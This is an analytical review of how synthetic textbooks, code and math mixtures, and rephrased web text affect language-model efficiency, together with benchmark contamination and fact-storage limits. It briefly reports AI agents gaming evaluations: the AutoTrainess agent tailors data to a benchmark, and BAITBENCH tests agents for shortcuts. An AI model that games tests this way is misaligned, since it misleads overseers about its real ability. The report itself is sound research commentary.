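Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, extended phi-1's recipe to everyday reasoning. They trained phi-1.5 on phi-1's data plus about 20 billion tokens of GPT-style textbook text on 20,000 topics. They also trained two variants with the same design, one on only filtered web text and code, and the other on a mixture of all of these data.

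| Benchmark | Web text and code | Mainly synthetic | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 17.2 | 34.1 | 41.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics, solved by writing code) | under 3 | 40.2 | 44.6 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 60.4 | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 74.3 | 76.6 | 77.0 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 47.8 | 47.6 | 48.4 |

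Synthetic text doubled the score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, but did not improve the score on HellaSwag, which Li and colleagues suggest depends more on memorised knowledge. Gains also extended beyond programming and mathematics. After subtracting the score expected from guessing, WinoGrande rose by 1.2 logits, compared with 0.9 for HumanEval. The model trained on the mixture scored seven points higher than phi-1.5 on HumanEval, but this gain is harder to interpret because that model trained on twice as many tokens.

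Llama-7B, which used about 36 times as much training compute as phi-1.5, scored 11% on HumanEval and 56.2% on HellaSwag. Phi-1.5's gain in training-compute efficiency over Llama-7B was therefore well above 36-fold on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and below 36-fold on HellaSwag.

The loss on factual recall is clearest in phi-4. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a training mix of 40% synthetic text, 15% rewritten web pages, 15% filtered web pages, 20% code, and 10% books, papers and similar sources. The synthetic text was made up of 50 kinds of dataset. To produce it, language models turned passages into exercises and discussions, criticised and revised their own answers, and wrote instructions to fit existing code, which the researchers checked by running it. For questions collected online, the researchers sampled several answers and discarded any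 question on which the answers all agreed (too easy) or never agreed (too hard or unclear).

Phi-4 and its predecessor phi-3 both have 14 billion parameters and nearly the same architecture. Phi-4 scored higher than phi-3 on HumanEval (82.6% versus 67.8%) but lower on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions (3.0% versus 7.6%). Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored lower than phi-4 on HumanEval (78.9%) and far higher on SimpleQA (20.9%). Size limits how many facts a model can store, but it does not explain the fall from phi-3, which is the same size as phi-4. Part of the fall may come from post-training, which included examples meant to discourage made-up answers and could have led phi-4 to decline more questions.

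Abdin and colleagues' tests on models before post-training avoid that problem. The first two rows of the table compare 13-billion-parameter models with phi-3, and the other three compare shorter, trillion-token runs with the final mixture. All figures are changes in points. TriviaQA is another test of factual recall.

| Training mixture | HumanEval | MATH | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
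| Synthetic text only | +12.1 | +4.9 | +0.8 | −14.8 |
| Half synthetic, half rewritten web pages | +13.3 | +8.1 | +0.3 | −7.7 |
| More synthetic text than the final mixture | −6.1 | +4.0 | +3.3 | −3.0 |
| More synthetic text and filtered web pages | −4.3 | −0.7 | −0.6 | +6.9 |
| Equal shares of synthetic, web and rewritten text | −1.2 | −5.4 | −3.3 | +3.3 |

In every row, recall rises or falls with the amount of real web text. Rewriting web pages preserves some of the facts, which is why recall drops only half as much in the second row as in the first. The programming results are less consistent. Additional synthetic text raised HumanEval by 12 points in one comparison and lowered it by 6 in another. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so 6 points is about ten problems, and the comparisons used different versions of the synthetic data.

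The latest Phi release, from March 2026, processes images as well as text. Aneja, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report*, report training it on 200 billion tokens of image and text data, compared with more than a trillion for comparable models. This training took four days on 240 processors, according to Microsoft's model card, *Phi-4-Reasoning-Vision-15B* (2026). But the reduction in data is smaller than it looks, because the model builds on phi-4, which was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Aneja and colleagues give phi-4's training data as 400 billion unique tokens, a figure that matches only its synthetic text.

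They also varied the amount of training data for two skills separately. Raising the number of computer-use examples from 150,000 to 850,000 lifted the score on a test of finding items on a screen from 29.8 to 60.0, while the score on a test of visual mathematics stayed at about 37. Tripling the mathematics examples had no consistent effect on the mathematics score, which fell by 1.4 points in one pair of runs and rose by 1.6 in the other. The larger datasets also meant more training, so the doubled screen score isn't purely a gain in efficiency, but the improvement was almost entirely in the skill that the new examples covered.

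### Adding code and mathematics

Developers have long believed that code improves reasoning in general. *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025) supported this with models of 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters, but the gains from adding code differed enormously between skills. Compared with training on text alone, reasoning scores rose by up to 8.2% and world knowledge scores by up to 4.2%, both in relative terms, while programming performance rose 12-fold.

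Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, varied the share of code from 0 to 90% while holding the total at 132 billion tokens. For each mixture, they trained models with 374 million parameters from five random starting points. More code improved performance on arithmetic, up to a share of 40 to 50%, and on translating sentences into logical formulas. It reduced performance on general knowledge, word structure and turning active sentences into passive ones.

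They tested whether training on more code widens the spread of scores across tasks. For each task in BIG-bench, a collection of 204 varied tests, they fitted a line relating score to the share of code in the training data. They then shuffled the shares at random to see how much the slopes would vary by chance. Code did widen the spread on multiple-choice tasks, where the real slopes varied significantly more than the shuffled ones (p = 0.0002), but the average slope was not significantly different.

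A second experiment kept the amount of ordinary text fixed and added code. Knowledge and language scores still fell as the share of code rose, so training on less ordinary text can't be the whole explanation. However, these models were small and might not have had the capacity to learn both.

In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), Zhao, Fang and colleagues challenged the belief that training on code improves reasoning, working at a much larger scale. They assembled 10 trillion tokens and trained models with and without code, replacing the missing code with more of the other data. They counted only standalone programs as code, so both versions kept text that mixes code with explanation, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages. Aryabumi and colleagues had counted web markup as code, so their gains may partly reflect the explanatory text that came with it.

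In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept the amount of mathematics fixed but replaced some of it with more structured material, such as worked derivations with explicit sub-goals and checks. The figures below appear to be relative changes in score, not percentage points.

| Mathematics benchmark | Effect of including code | Effect of more structured mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +0.4% | −6.3% |
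| CMath | −3.0% | −2.0% |
| MathBench | −10.2% | +14.5% |
| College Math | −12.5% | +30.1% |
| MATH | −22.6% | +23.2% |
| OlympiadBench | −47.2% | +47.8% |

Both changes had little effect on easy problems and a large effect on hard ones. Some of that contrast arises because the changes are measured in relative terms. A fall from 10% to 5% halves a model's score, while a fall from 80% to 75% lowers it by only 6%. The first column also exaggerates the harm that code does, because removing code made room for more mathematics. The second column doesn't have this problem, and relative units can't explain its losses on the two easiest tests.

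Removing mathematics from the training data showed that programming involves more than one skill. Models trained with mathematics scored 37% higher on Codeforces contest problems and 11% higher on LiveCodeBench, another programming test, than models trained without it. They scored 17% lower on CRUXEval, which tests whether a model can predict what a given program will do, and 6% lower on MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks. A study that used only one of these benchmarks could report either a gain or a loss for programming. Zhao and colleagues found the same general pattern in ordinary models with 1 and 5 billion parameters, so it probably isn't specific to one model design.

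### Filtering and rephrasing web text

A developer can also keep the subject matter the same and change only which pages the model trains on, or how they are worded. FineWeb-Edu applies the idea behind phi-1's filter to general web pages, using a classifier that rates how educational each page is. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) tested this filter and other ways of choosing synthetic text. Each run continued training the same small model for 200 steps.

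| Benchmark | Random choice | FineWeb-Edu filter | GREATS, the method with the best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) | 9.8 | 17.8 | 24.2 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 41.0 | 38.1 | 38.9 |
| PIQA | 66.2 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
| HellaSwag | 31.0 | 30.9 | 30.8 |
| MMLU | 23.2 | 22.9 | 23.9 |
| Average of all eight tests | 30.4 | 30.3 | 31.9 |

The best method, the FineWeb-Edu filter, had a higher average than random choice across the eight benchmarks only because of its SQuAD score. It scored lower than random choice on each of the other seven, averaging 33.0 against 33.3, so its higher overall average does not show a general improvement. The SQuAD score was also unstable, falling from 17.8 to 7.2 when the same filter was used with ten times as much rephrasing. MMLU scores stayed at the level of guessing throughout, and the runs were too short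 and the model too weak to judge the filter's value in full pre-training.

Results for rephrasing are more robust. *BeyondWeb* (2025) used language models to rewrite 10 billion tokens of web text, then trained new models on the rewritten text and 10 billion ordinary tokens. Their average scores were 3.4 to 4.4 points above a baseline of 45.5%. The weakest of the four rewriting models, OLMo-2-7B, produced the best training text, so the gain is unlikely to have come mainly from the knowledge of a stronger model.

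*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tested whether such gains exceed random variation. Across 72 runs at four model sizes, synthetic text raised the score by 4.7 to 5.2, while varying the random starting point and the order of the data changed it by less than 0.5. The gain varied by skill here too, and models still needed the original web pages for everyday reasoning and varied language. The paper also reports fewer matches with benchmark questions in the rephrased text (735 documents per billion tokens) than in its source (841). This is weak evidence against contamination, since such searches can miss reworded questions.

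The saving looks much smaller when researchers measure it without a benchmark. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) started with 200 million tokens from DataComp-LM, an open project for comparing training sets. Adding up to 32 rephrasings of each document helped a 300-million-parameter model predict unseen text from the same source as well as if it had 1.48 times as much real text. Question format can't inflate this result, but the saving is in text rather than compute, and the model had very little text to begin with, so the result isn't directly comparable with phi-1's figure of 220.

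### Better teaching or closer resemblance to the test

These gains may arise because well-organised text helps a model learn a skill from fewer examples, or because training on such text amounts to training on the test task. Abdin and colleagues say that synthetic text proceeds in small steps that a model can follow, which fits the first explanation, and that its format is close to the answers they want from the finished model, which fits the second. Lower scores on other skills don't show which explanation is right, because with a fixed amount of training, adding text of either kind leaves less room for everything else.

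Making training data resemble a benchmark can by itself produce large gains. *AutoTrainess* (2026) describes an AI agent that trains other models. When the agent had instructions for reshaping data to fit the benchmark, it built long rewriting and role-play tasks in the style of ArenaHard, a benchmark of demanding user requests, and did well on it. Without those instructions, it collected broader writing data, and the score levelled off much lower.

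Frontier models may also benefit from training on material that resembles a test. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar problems, up from a previous record of 7.8%. On Witness, another puzzle test, it was statistically tied with two rivals. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, considers this difference consistent with training on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3, though the two tests may also demand different skills.

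Withholding a whole type of problem from training is one way to separate the explanations. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) mixed web text with artificial arithmetic problems that included multiplication followed by addition, but never addition followed by multiplication. A model with 152 million parameters solved all 200 held-out problems by a third of the way through training, while models trained without the arithmetic solved none. Recalling training examples can't explain this result, although problems in the two orders look much alike.

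Another way to test whether format explains a gain is to score form and content separately. Petty and colleagues suspected that code helped models write logical formulas merely by teaching them to balance brackets. They measured how often the models balanced brackets and found that code made almost no difference, so the improvement came from putting the right words in the right places. Transfer between subjects is also informative. Mathematical text doesn't look like a programming contest, so the 37% gain it produced on Codeforces is hard to explain by format.

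Phi-1's training exercises closely resembled HumanEval, as both ask for a short Python function that fits a written description. Gunasekar and colleagues searched the exercises for close matches to HumanEval problems, comparing both meaning and code structure. They then removed the matching exercises and retrained the model.

| HumanEval problems | Number | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained | StarCoder with prompt |
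|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close match, strict definition | 71 | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| No close match | 93 | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| Close match, loose definition | 116 | 59.5% | 52.6% | 45.7% |
| No close match | 48 | 29.2% | 27.1% | 31.2% |

"Textbooks Are All You Need" tested for contamination by removing training exercises that closely matched HumanEval problems and retraining phi-1. Under the loose definition of a match, this removed 40% of the exercises and lowered phi-1's overall score from 50.6% to 45.1%, still above StarCoder's 41.5%. The paper concludes that contamination doesn't explain the result. But phi-1's lead over StarCoder comes entirely from problems with a close match in the exercises. The two models score about the same on the other problems, as they also did on 50 newly written ones.

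On problems unlike its exercises, phi-1 matched StarCoder with 220 times less training compute. This supports a multiplier of roughly that size on such problems, before counting the compute used to generate the synthetic text. It doesn't support the figure of 3,700, which depends on phi-1's overall score of 50.6%. Phi-1 reached that score only with the help of test problems that closely resembled its exercises.

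## Storing facts compared with learning to reason

The Phi models gained more on programming than on factual recall, and the usual explanation is that facts and procedures take up space in a network differently. A procedure such as long multiplication is short, and a model that has learned it can apply it to any pair of numbers. A fact, such as the year a museum opened, doesn't follow from anything else the model knows. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimates that general knowledge narrows a founding year to about 500 candidates. Picking one of them takes about 9 bits of information, or the answers to about nine evenly balanced yes-or-no questions. A better algorithm can't remove those 9 bits, so the model has to use some of its parameters to store them. If this is right, efficiency gains should be small on tests of recall and can be large on tests of reasoning.

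### How many facts a parameter can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information networks can store using short biographies of invented people. A program wrote each biography from a random name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Because these values were random, the researchers knew how much information the biographies contained. They trained networks of many sizes from scratch on up to 20 million people, then used each network's remaining errors to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. Storage levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of network shapes and types of data.

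Models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact, usually in varied wording, to store 2 bits per parameter. Other conditions lowered this capacity, sometimes drastically. Where Allen-Zhu and Li give only the factor by which capacity fell, the table shows the equivalent in bits.

| Condition | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures to each fact | 2 |
| The same, with parameters rounded to 8 bits after training | 2 |
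| The same, with parameters rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 |
| Mixture of experts (only 8.8% of parameters active for each token) | about 1.5 |
| 100 exposures | 1 |
| 100 exposures, Llama or Mistral design | about 0.8 |
| 100 exposures, with seven parts junk text to one part useful | about 0.05 |
| The same junk, with a marker in front of useful text | about 0.5 |

As an example, take a model with 1 billion parameters, which could hold 2 billion bits. The invented people have 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and 2 pronouns, so one person's details take

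log2(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6 bits

Recording which names exist adds about 2 bits per person. At about 50 bits per person, the model could store facts about roughly 40 million people, or 200 million facts at five per person. At the same 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

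Filling a model this full takes a lot of training compute. Showing the 1-billion-parameter model 40 million people 1,000 times each requires 40 billion biographies. With 100 exposures each, the model would store about 20 million people after 2 billion biographies. Doubling the number of stored people by repetition therefore takes 20 times the compute. Doubling the model's size and keeping 100 exposures takes 4 times the compute, because both the model and the text double. When facts are rare, storing more of them takes less compute with a larger model than with more repetition.

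Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings instead of biographies, so the model had no pattern to learn. They measured how much of each string the model had memorised by how much its predictions shortened the string's description. As they enlarged the data set, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at an average of 3.5 bits per parameter in 16-bit precision and 3.8 in 32-bit, with a headline figure of 3.6. Doubling the memory for each parameter therefore added less than a tenth to what the model stored. These averages come from networks with fewer than 7 million parameters, so applying the figure to large models is an extrapolation.

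When Morris and colleagues trained a network on ordinary text, its memorisation of specific passages rose until the network reached its storage capacity, then declined as the network learned reusable patterns. This supports the idea that a general rule takes up less space than separate examples.

The exact number of bits per parameter is less certain. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' approach with random labels and found only about 0.8. At 0.8 to 3.6 bits per parameter, the example model would store information about roughly 15 million to 75 million people. The experiments agree more closely that storage grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

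Reasoning also requires a minimum number of parameters. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025), researchers trained models on a network of linked facts and tested them on links missing from the training data. With enough training, all models at or above a minimum size reached the same lowest error. That minimum size grew with the complexity of the network of facts.

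### Larger models for knowledge, more text for code

If facts need storage, a developer with a fixed compute budget should train a larger model on less text for knowledge tests than for reasoning tests. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, using code to stand in for reasoning. At nine budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, they trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters, giving smaller models more text to keep compute equal within each budget. For each test, they found the model size with the lowest prediction error on the correct answers. The best size was larger for knowledge tests than for general text, and smaller for code tests. The researchers found this pattern in one group of test sets and confirmed it in a second group they had set aside.

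Part of this difference comes from the training mix, which was 58% knowledge-rich text and 20% code. Raising the share of text relevant to a skill also raises the best model size for that skill, so this mix alone would favour larger models for knowledge. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied the share of knowledge-rich text from 22% to 85% and the share of code from 11% to more than 80%. At equal shares, the best model size was still larger for knowledge than for code, and it rose faster as the share grew.

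The check covered only the smallest compute budget, where the preference for larger models on knowledge tests was strongest. One of the knowledge tests is SQuAD, whose questions normally come with a passage containing the answer. The result is evidence of a real difference between the skills, but it doesn't show how large that difference is in frontier models.

It also concerns how best to divide compute between model size and training text, not how much compute a new method saves. At the smallest compute budget, the choice of validation text changed the estimated best model size by more than 30%. Error changes slowly near the best size, so a mistake of about that size wastes little compute. Larger departures matter more. For example, developers now train small models on extra text, which suits code better than recall of facts.

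### Fact recall by model size and date

Larger released models recall more facts. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), recall rose linearly with the logarithm of parameter count across 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. *KoSimpleQA* (2025) reports that scores on a Korean version of SimpleQA rose within one model family from 3.6 at 0.5 billion parameters to 32.6 at 14 billion. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on obscure facts that sources describe differently. Open models under 10 billion parameters recalled the complete answer 5% of the time on average, compared with 52% for the best model above a trillion. Comparing an average with a best result exaggerates the gap, but the direction matches the other two studies.

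The effect of release date is much weaker. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compares its own questions with four standard benchmarks, using developers' published scores for open models. The table gives the improvement at a fixed number of parameters.

| Benchmark | Models | Points gained per month at fixed size | Share of variation that size explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (recall) | 10 | 0.03 | 90% |
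| MMLU (academic subjects) | 30 | 0.58 | 71% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder, more reasoning) | 25 | 0.82 | 69% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 1.99 | 52% |

Small models have improved faster on benchmarks that depend more on reasoning. The SimpleQA estimate comes from only ten models, but the larger set of probes gives a similar result. On those probes, a year of progress was equivalent to having about 1.3 times the parameters (95% interval roughly 0.9 to 1.8), far below the 11-fold general trend.

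Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, re-examined an earlier version of the study and found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that the scoring code didn't match the paper. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from about 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. But the lack of progress over time held up in every test they tried, including comparisons within single developers and model families. The later version of the study uses simpler scoring and removes many of the faulty questions.

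However, a model can score lower because it declines to answer, not because it knows less. On one tier of obscure questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% of the time, while its successor, Sonnet 4, declined 85% of the time. Sonnet 4's overall score was 21.5 points lower, although it may have known just as much. *Beyond Questions* (2026) found a similar effect when it had nine GPT models write out what they knew about 200 subjects. Their combined score for accuracy and coverage rose from 0.19 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.51 for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.2 departed from the trend because it stated few facts, though most of them were correct. If newer open models also decline more often, the estimated yearly gain of 1.3 is too low.

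Even so, small models have improved far less at recalling facts than at mathematics. Between September 2023 and June 2026, recall at a fixed size rose by about 4 points, equivalent to doubling the parameters, or at most multiplying them by about 5. On MATH Level 5, Zhang and colleagues found a rise at a fixed size equivalent to multiplying the parameters by thousands. The periods and methods differ, and practice on the question type may account for much of the rise in mathematics. But almost all of that rise would have to be spurious for small models to have caught up as fast on facts as on mathematics.

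Individual models show the same imbalance. Willison (2026) noted in August that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point behind open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. The size trend in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* implies that a model with 27 billion parameters should score about 23 points lower on recall than one with 753 billion. The same Qwen model scores only 20 on a newer version of the index (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.8 27B*), so the near-tie may depend on which tests the index includes.

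*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a separate recall test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. On the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis measured about 17% accuracy for Qwen3.8 27B and 68% for Claude Fable 5.1, the best result. Fable is also a stronger model overall, so a difference in stored facts may not explain the whole gap.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models are weaker evidence. OpenAI reports that the 120-billion-parameter version comes close to its o4-mini model on the main capability tests. But BusinessGhana's *OpenAI launches two open AI reasoning models* reports that it made up answers to 49% of questions about people, against 36% for o4-mini. OpenAI attributes this to the limited world knowledge of smaller models. However, the 20-billion-parameter version did only slightly worse, at 53%, and such rates also depend on how often a model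 guesses instead of declining to answer.

### Evidence that better training can improve recall

A storage limit explains the lack of progress only if models already store as much as they can, and several results suggest that many do not. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, when the training data included junk, marking the useful text let the model store ten times as much useful knowledge. The marker worked like a website's name at the top of a page, and the model learned which sources were worth remembering without being told.

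*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) describes a method in which a model generates its own study material from documents and then trains on it. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 66% of SimpleQA questions based on Wikipedia, compared with about 16% for ordinary fine-tuning, as implied by the reported improvement. The model had studied the source documents for the test, so its score is little evidence of how well it would recall facts from elsewhere. A broader version, trained on a trillion generated tokens about Wikipedia, outperformed models with hundreds of billions of parameters on factual questions. If "hundreds of billions" means 200 billion or more, this is equivalent to increasing the number of parameters at least 25-fold.

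The Active Reading result is consistent with the storage limit. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 16 billion bits, enough for Wikipedia by Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate. Ordinary training repeats most facts too rarely to use that space well. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that models recalled the names of prominent institutions and places 73% of the time but their founding years only 47% of the time, presumably because far fewer pages mention the year. Rewriting the sources repeats such facts more often.

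Developers may also have had little reason to improve recall of very obscure facts. One reader of Sturb and LawrenceC's analysis doubted that training on such facts is worth the money. Flat recall scores could therefore reflect developers' priorities as much as a physical limit.

Models sometimes fail to recall facts they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguished these failures from cases where the model had never stored the fact. Frontier models had stored 95–98% of the tested facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. With reasoning switched on, that fell to 11–12%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Storage was therefore the main obstacle for the smallest models, while the largest had more to gain from better retrieval.

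Reasoning helps recall even when a question has no intermediate steps. According to *Thinking to Recall* (2026), 90% of the questions in a checked version of SimpleQA ask for a single fact, and reasoning helps mainly by making facts easier to retrieve. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, switching reasoning on added 2.3 points on average across 30 pairs of models, but the benefit disappeared on the most obscure questions, since reasoning can't retrieve facts a model never stored.

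Many benchmarks also require both abilities. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 24 benchmarks by the ability they mainly require, but treated the difference as a matter of degree. Suppose that each question on a science test requires one recalled fact and one chain of reasoning, and that success at each is independent. If a model recalls the fact 60% of the time and reasons correctly 50% of the time, it scores 30%. Raising reasoning to 90% lifts the score to 54%, but no improvement in reasoning can take it past 60%. Scores on a mixed benchmark can therefore rise rapidly for years before missing facts limit them.

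Outside such tests, a model can look facts up. In *Thinking While Speaking* (2025), a larger model supplied information to small ones as they answered SimpleQA questions. Even a model with 135 million parameters gave answers that agreed with the supplied information about 90% of the time. The larger model still had to store the facts. A search engine can supply them without using any model's parameters, which is why Toolformer could gain so much on factual questions.

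### The difference that storage predicts

If a model's storage is already full, a better algorithm should not increase the number of facts it holds per parameter. This limit could therefore explain the whole gap between recall and the general trend when efficiency is measured in parameters. But better training can raise recall at a fixed model size, so some of the gap must come from how developers choose and repeat their data. The available studies don't show how much.

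The predicted difference is smaller when measured in training compute. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a mixture-of-experts model needed about 1.3 times as many parameters as an ordinary model to store the same facts, but used 8.8% of them for each token. With the same amount of training text, it would therefore need about 11% of the ordinary model's compute, a roughly ninefold reduction for pure recall. In released mixture-of-experts models, recall also follows total parameters more closely than active parameters, although Sturb and LawrenceC argue that the narrow range of active parameter counts exaggerates the contrast.

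Longer training can instead lower the compute-equivalent gain on facts. If a new model has the same size and recall as an old one but was trained on several times as much text, its gain is below 1. Estimates based on recall could therefore show either a gain or a loss in training-compute efficiency even when the number of facts stored per parameter hardly changes.

Storing facts matters most for benchmarks such as SimpleQA, somewhat for MMLU, and very little for school mathematics or instruction following. It can't explain why Minerva gained far more on MATH than on GSM8k, since both tests depend mainly on reasoning.

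## Retests with fresh questions

Phi-1's lead over StarCoder came entirely from test problems that resembled its training exercises. Some of the apparent efficiency of other new or small models may likewise come from leaked questions or from practice on the type of question a benchmark uses. Researchers have checked for this by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty, and by giving every model the same practice before the test.

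### How an inflated score becomes a multiplier

Leaked questions inflate estimates of efficiency gains more on benchmarks where scores rise slowly with compute. Suppose a leak raises a new model's score by 8 percentage points but doesn't affect older models. If tenfold training compute adds 12 points on a benchmark, the leak has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(8/12), or 4.6. If tenfold compute adds 30 points, the same leak is equivalent to multiplying compute by only 10^(8/30), or 1.8.

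Inflation also multiplies the real gain instead of adding to it. If better methods raise the score by d, the leak raises it by i, and tenfold compute raises it by k, the measured gain is

10^((d + i)/k) = 10^(d/k) × 10^(i/k)

The 8-point leak would make a real 5-fold gain look like a 23-fold gain on the first benchmark and a 9-fold gain on the second.

A leak that raises old and new scores equally leaves the estimate unchanged, because only the difference between them enters the formula. A leak can even lower the estimate if larger models memorise more of the leaked questions, because scores then rise faster with compute, and the steeper slope makes any improvement in method look smaller.

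Besides reworded questions, searches of the training data can miss datasets derived from a benchmark. These can carry the benchmark's content without containing an exact copy, according to *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents take shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Information can also leak without training on the questions, if a developer tests many versions of a model on the same benchmark and keeps the one that scores best. A fresh set of questions can reveal all three problems, because it measures their effect on the score.

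### GSM1k, a replacement for GSM8K

GSM8K's school mathematics problems have been public since 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes a private replacement called GSM1k. Annotators saw three GSM8K problems that took a given number of steps, then wrote new ones of the same length without using a language model. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded any problem whose answers disagreed. Of 2,108 initial problems, 1,375 passed every check. The researchers kept 1,205, chosen so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's.

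They then checked that GSM1k and GSM8K were equally hard. Nineteen annotators tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Another 14 annotators solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 from GSM8K. If anything, the GSM1k problems are slightly easier, so difficulty is unlikely to explain lower scores on them. Models trained before GSM8K existed also did about equally well on both sets, but this is weak evidence because the largest GPT-2 solved under 1% of either.

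The table gives scores with the standard prompt, which includes five solved problems from GSM8K's training set. The alternative prompt uses solved problems from elsewhere. A negative drop means the model did better on the new questions.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop, standard prompt | Drop, alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
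| phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| phi-1.5 | 32.4% | 27.4% | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Phi-3-medium-128k | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.2% | 54.4% | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

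The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new questions than on the originals at almost every size. For a model that solves about half the problems, the gap between the two scores has a standard error of around 2 points, so a consistent drop across a family is more convincing than a drop in any single model.

The size of the drop from GSM8K to GSM1k depends on the prompt. Across six Phi models, it averages 3.8 points with the standard prompt and 2.3 with the alternative. With the standard prompt, DeepSeek-Math solved 19% of GSM8K and 22% of GSM1k, which suggests no inflation, but with the alternative it solved 76% and 70%. The standard prompt probably hid the drop because the automatic marker rejected answers in an unexpected format.

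These drops translate into small multipliers because GSM8K scores rise steeply with model size. PaLM's rose by about 1.9 logits for each tenfold increase. On GSM8K, phi-2 narrowly beat Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters, but on GSM1k it trailed by 4 points. At PaLM's slope, a 4-point deficit corresponds to a factor of about 1.2 in size, so phi-2's saving in parameters shrinks from slightly over 25-fold to about 20-fold. Yi-6B-Chat's 8-point drop, or 0.34 logits, corresponds to a factor of 1.5. On a benchmark with a slope of only 0.25 logits, the same drop would correspond to a factor of 22.

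### Why some models dropped and others didn't

The leading models of 2024 showed little or no inflation. Zhang, Da and colleagues consider two explanations. Developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones. The researchers lean towards better reasoning, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and its developer is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. High scores also left less room for inflation, since a model that can solve 93% of the problems without having seen them can't gain 8 points from a leak. The April version of Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped by 3.5 points with the alternative prompt, but one such result among more than 60 models could be chance.

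The researchers tested whether leaks caused the drops by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K questions, since models tend to assign higher probability to text they were trained on. Scores tended to drop more for models that assigned the questions higher probability, but the relationship was modest (rank correlation 0.36).

The exceptions suggest that leaked questions aren't the only cause of the drops. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but assigned the questions relatively low probability. Its training used a reward model that scored individual steps of a solution, which may have passed on information about the right reasoning without the questions themselves. The Llemma models assigned the questions high probability, and their public training data contains a few GSM8K problems, but their scores hardly dropped. A small leak may therefore have no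 visible effect on the score.

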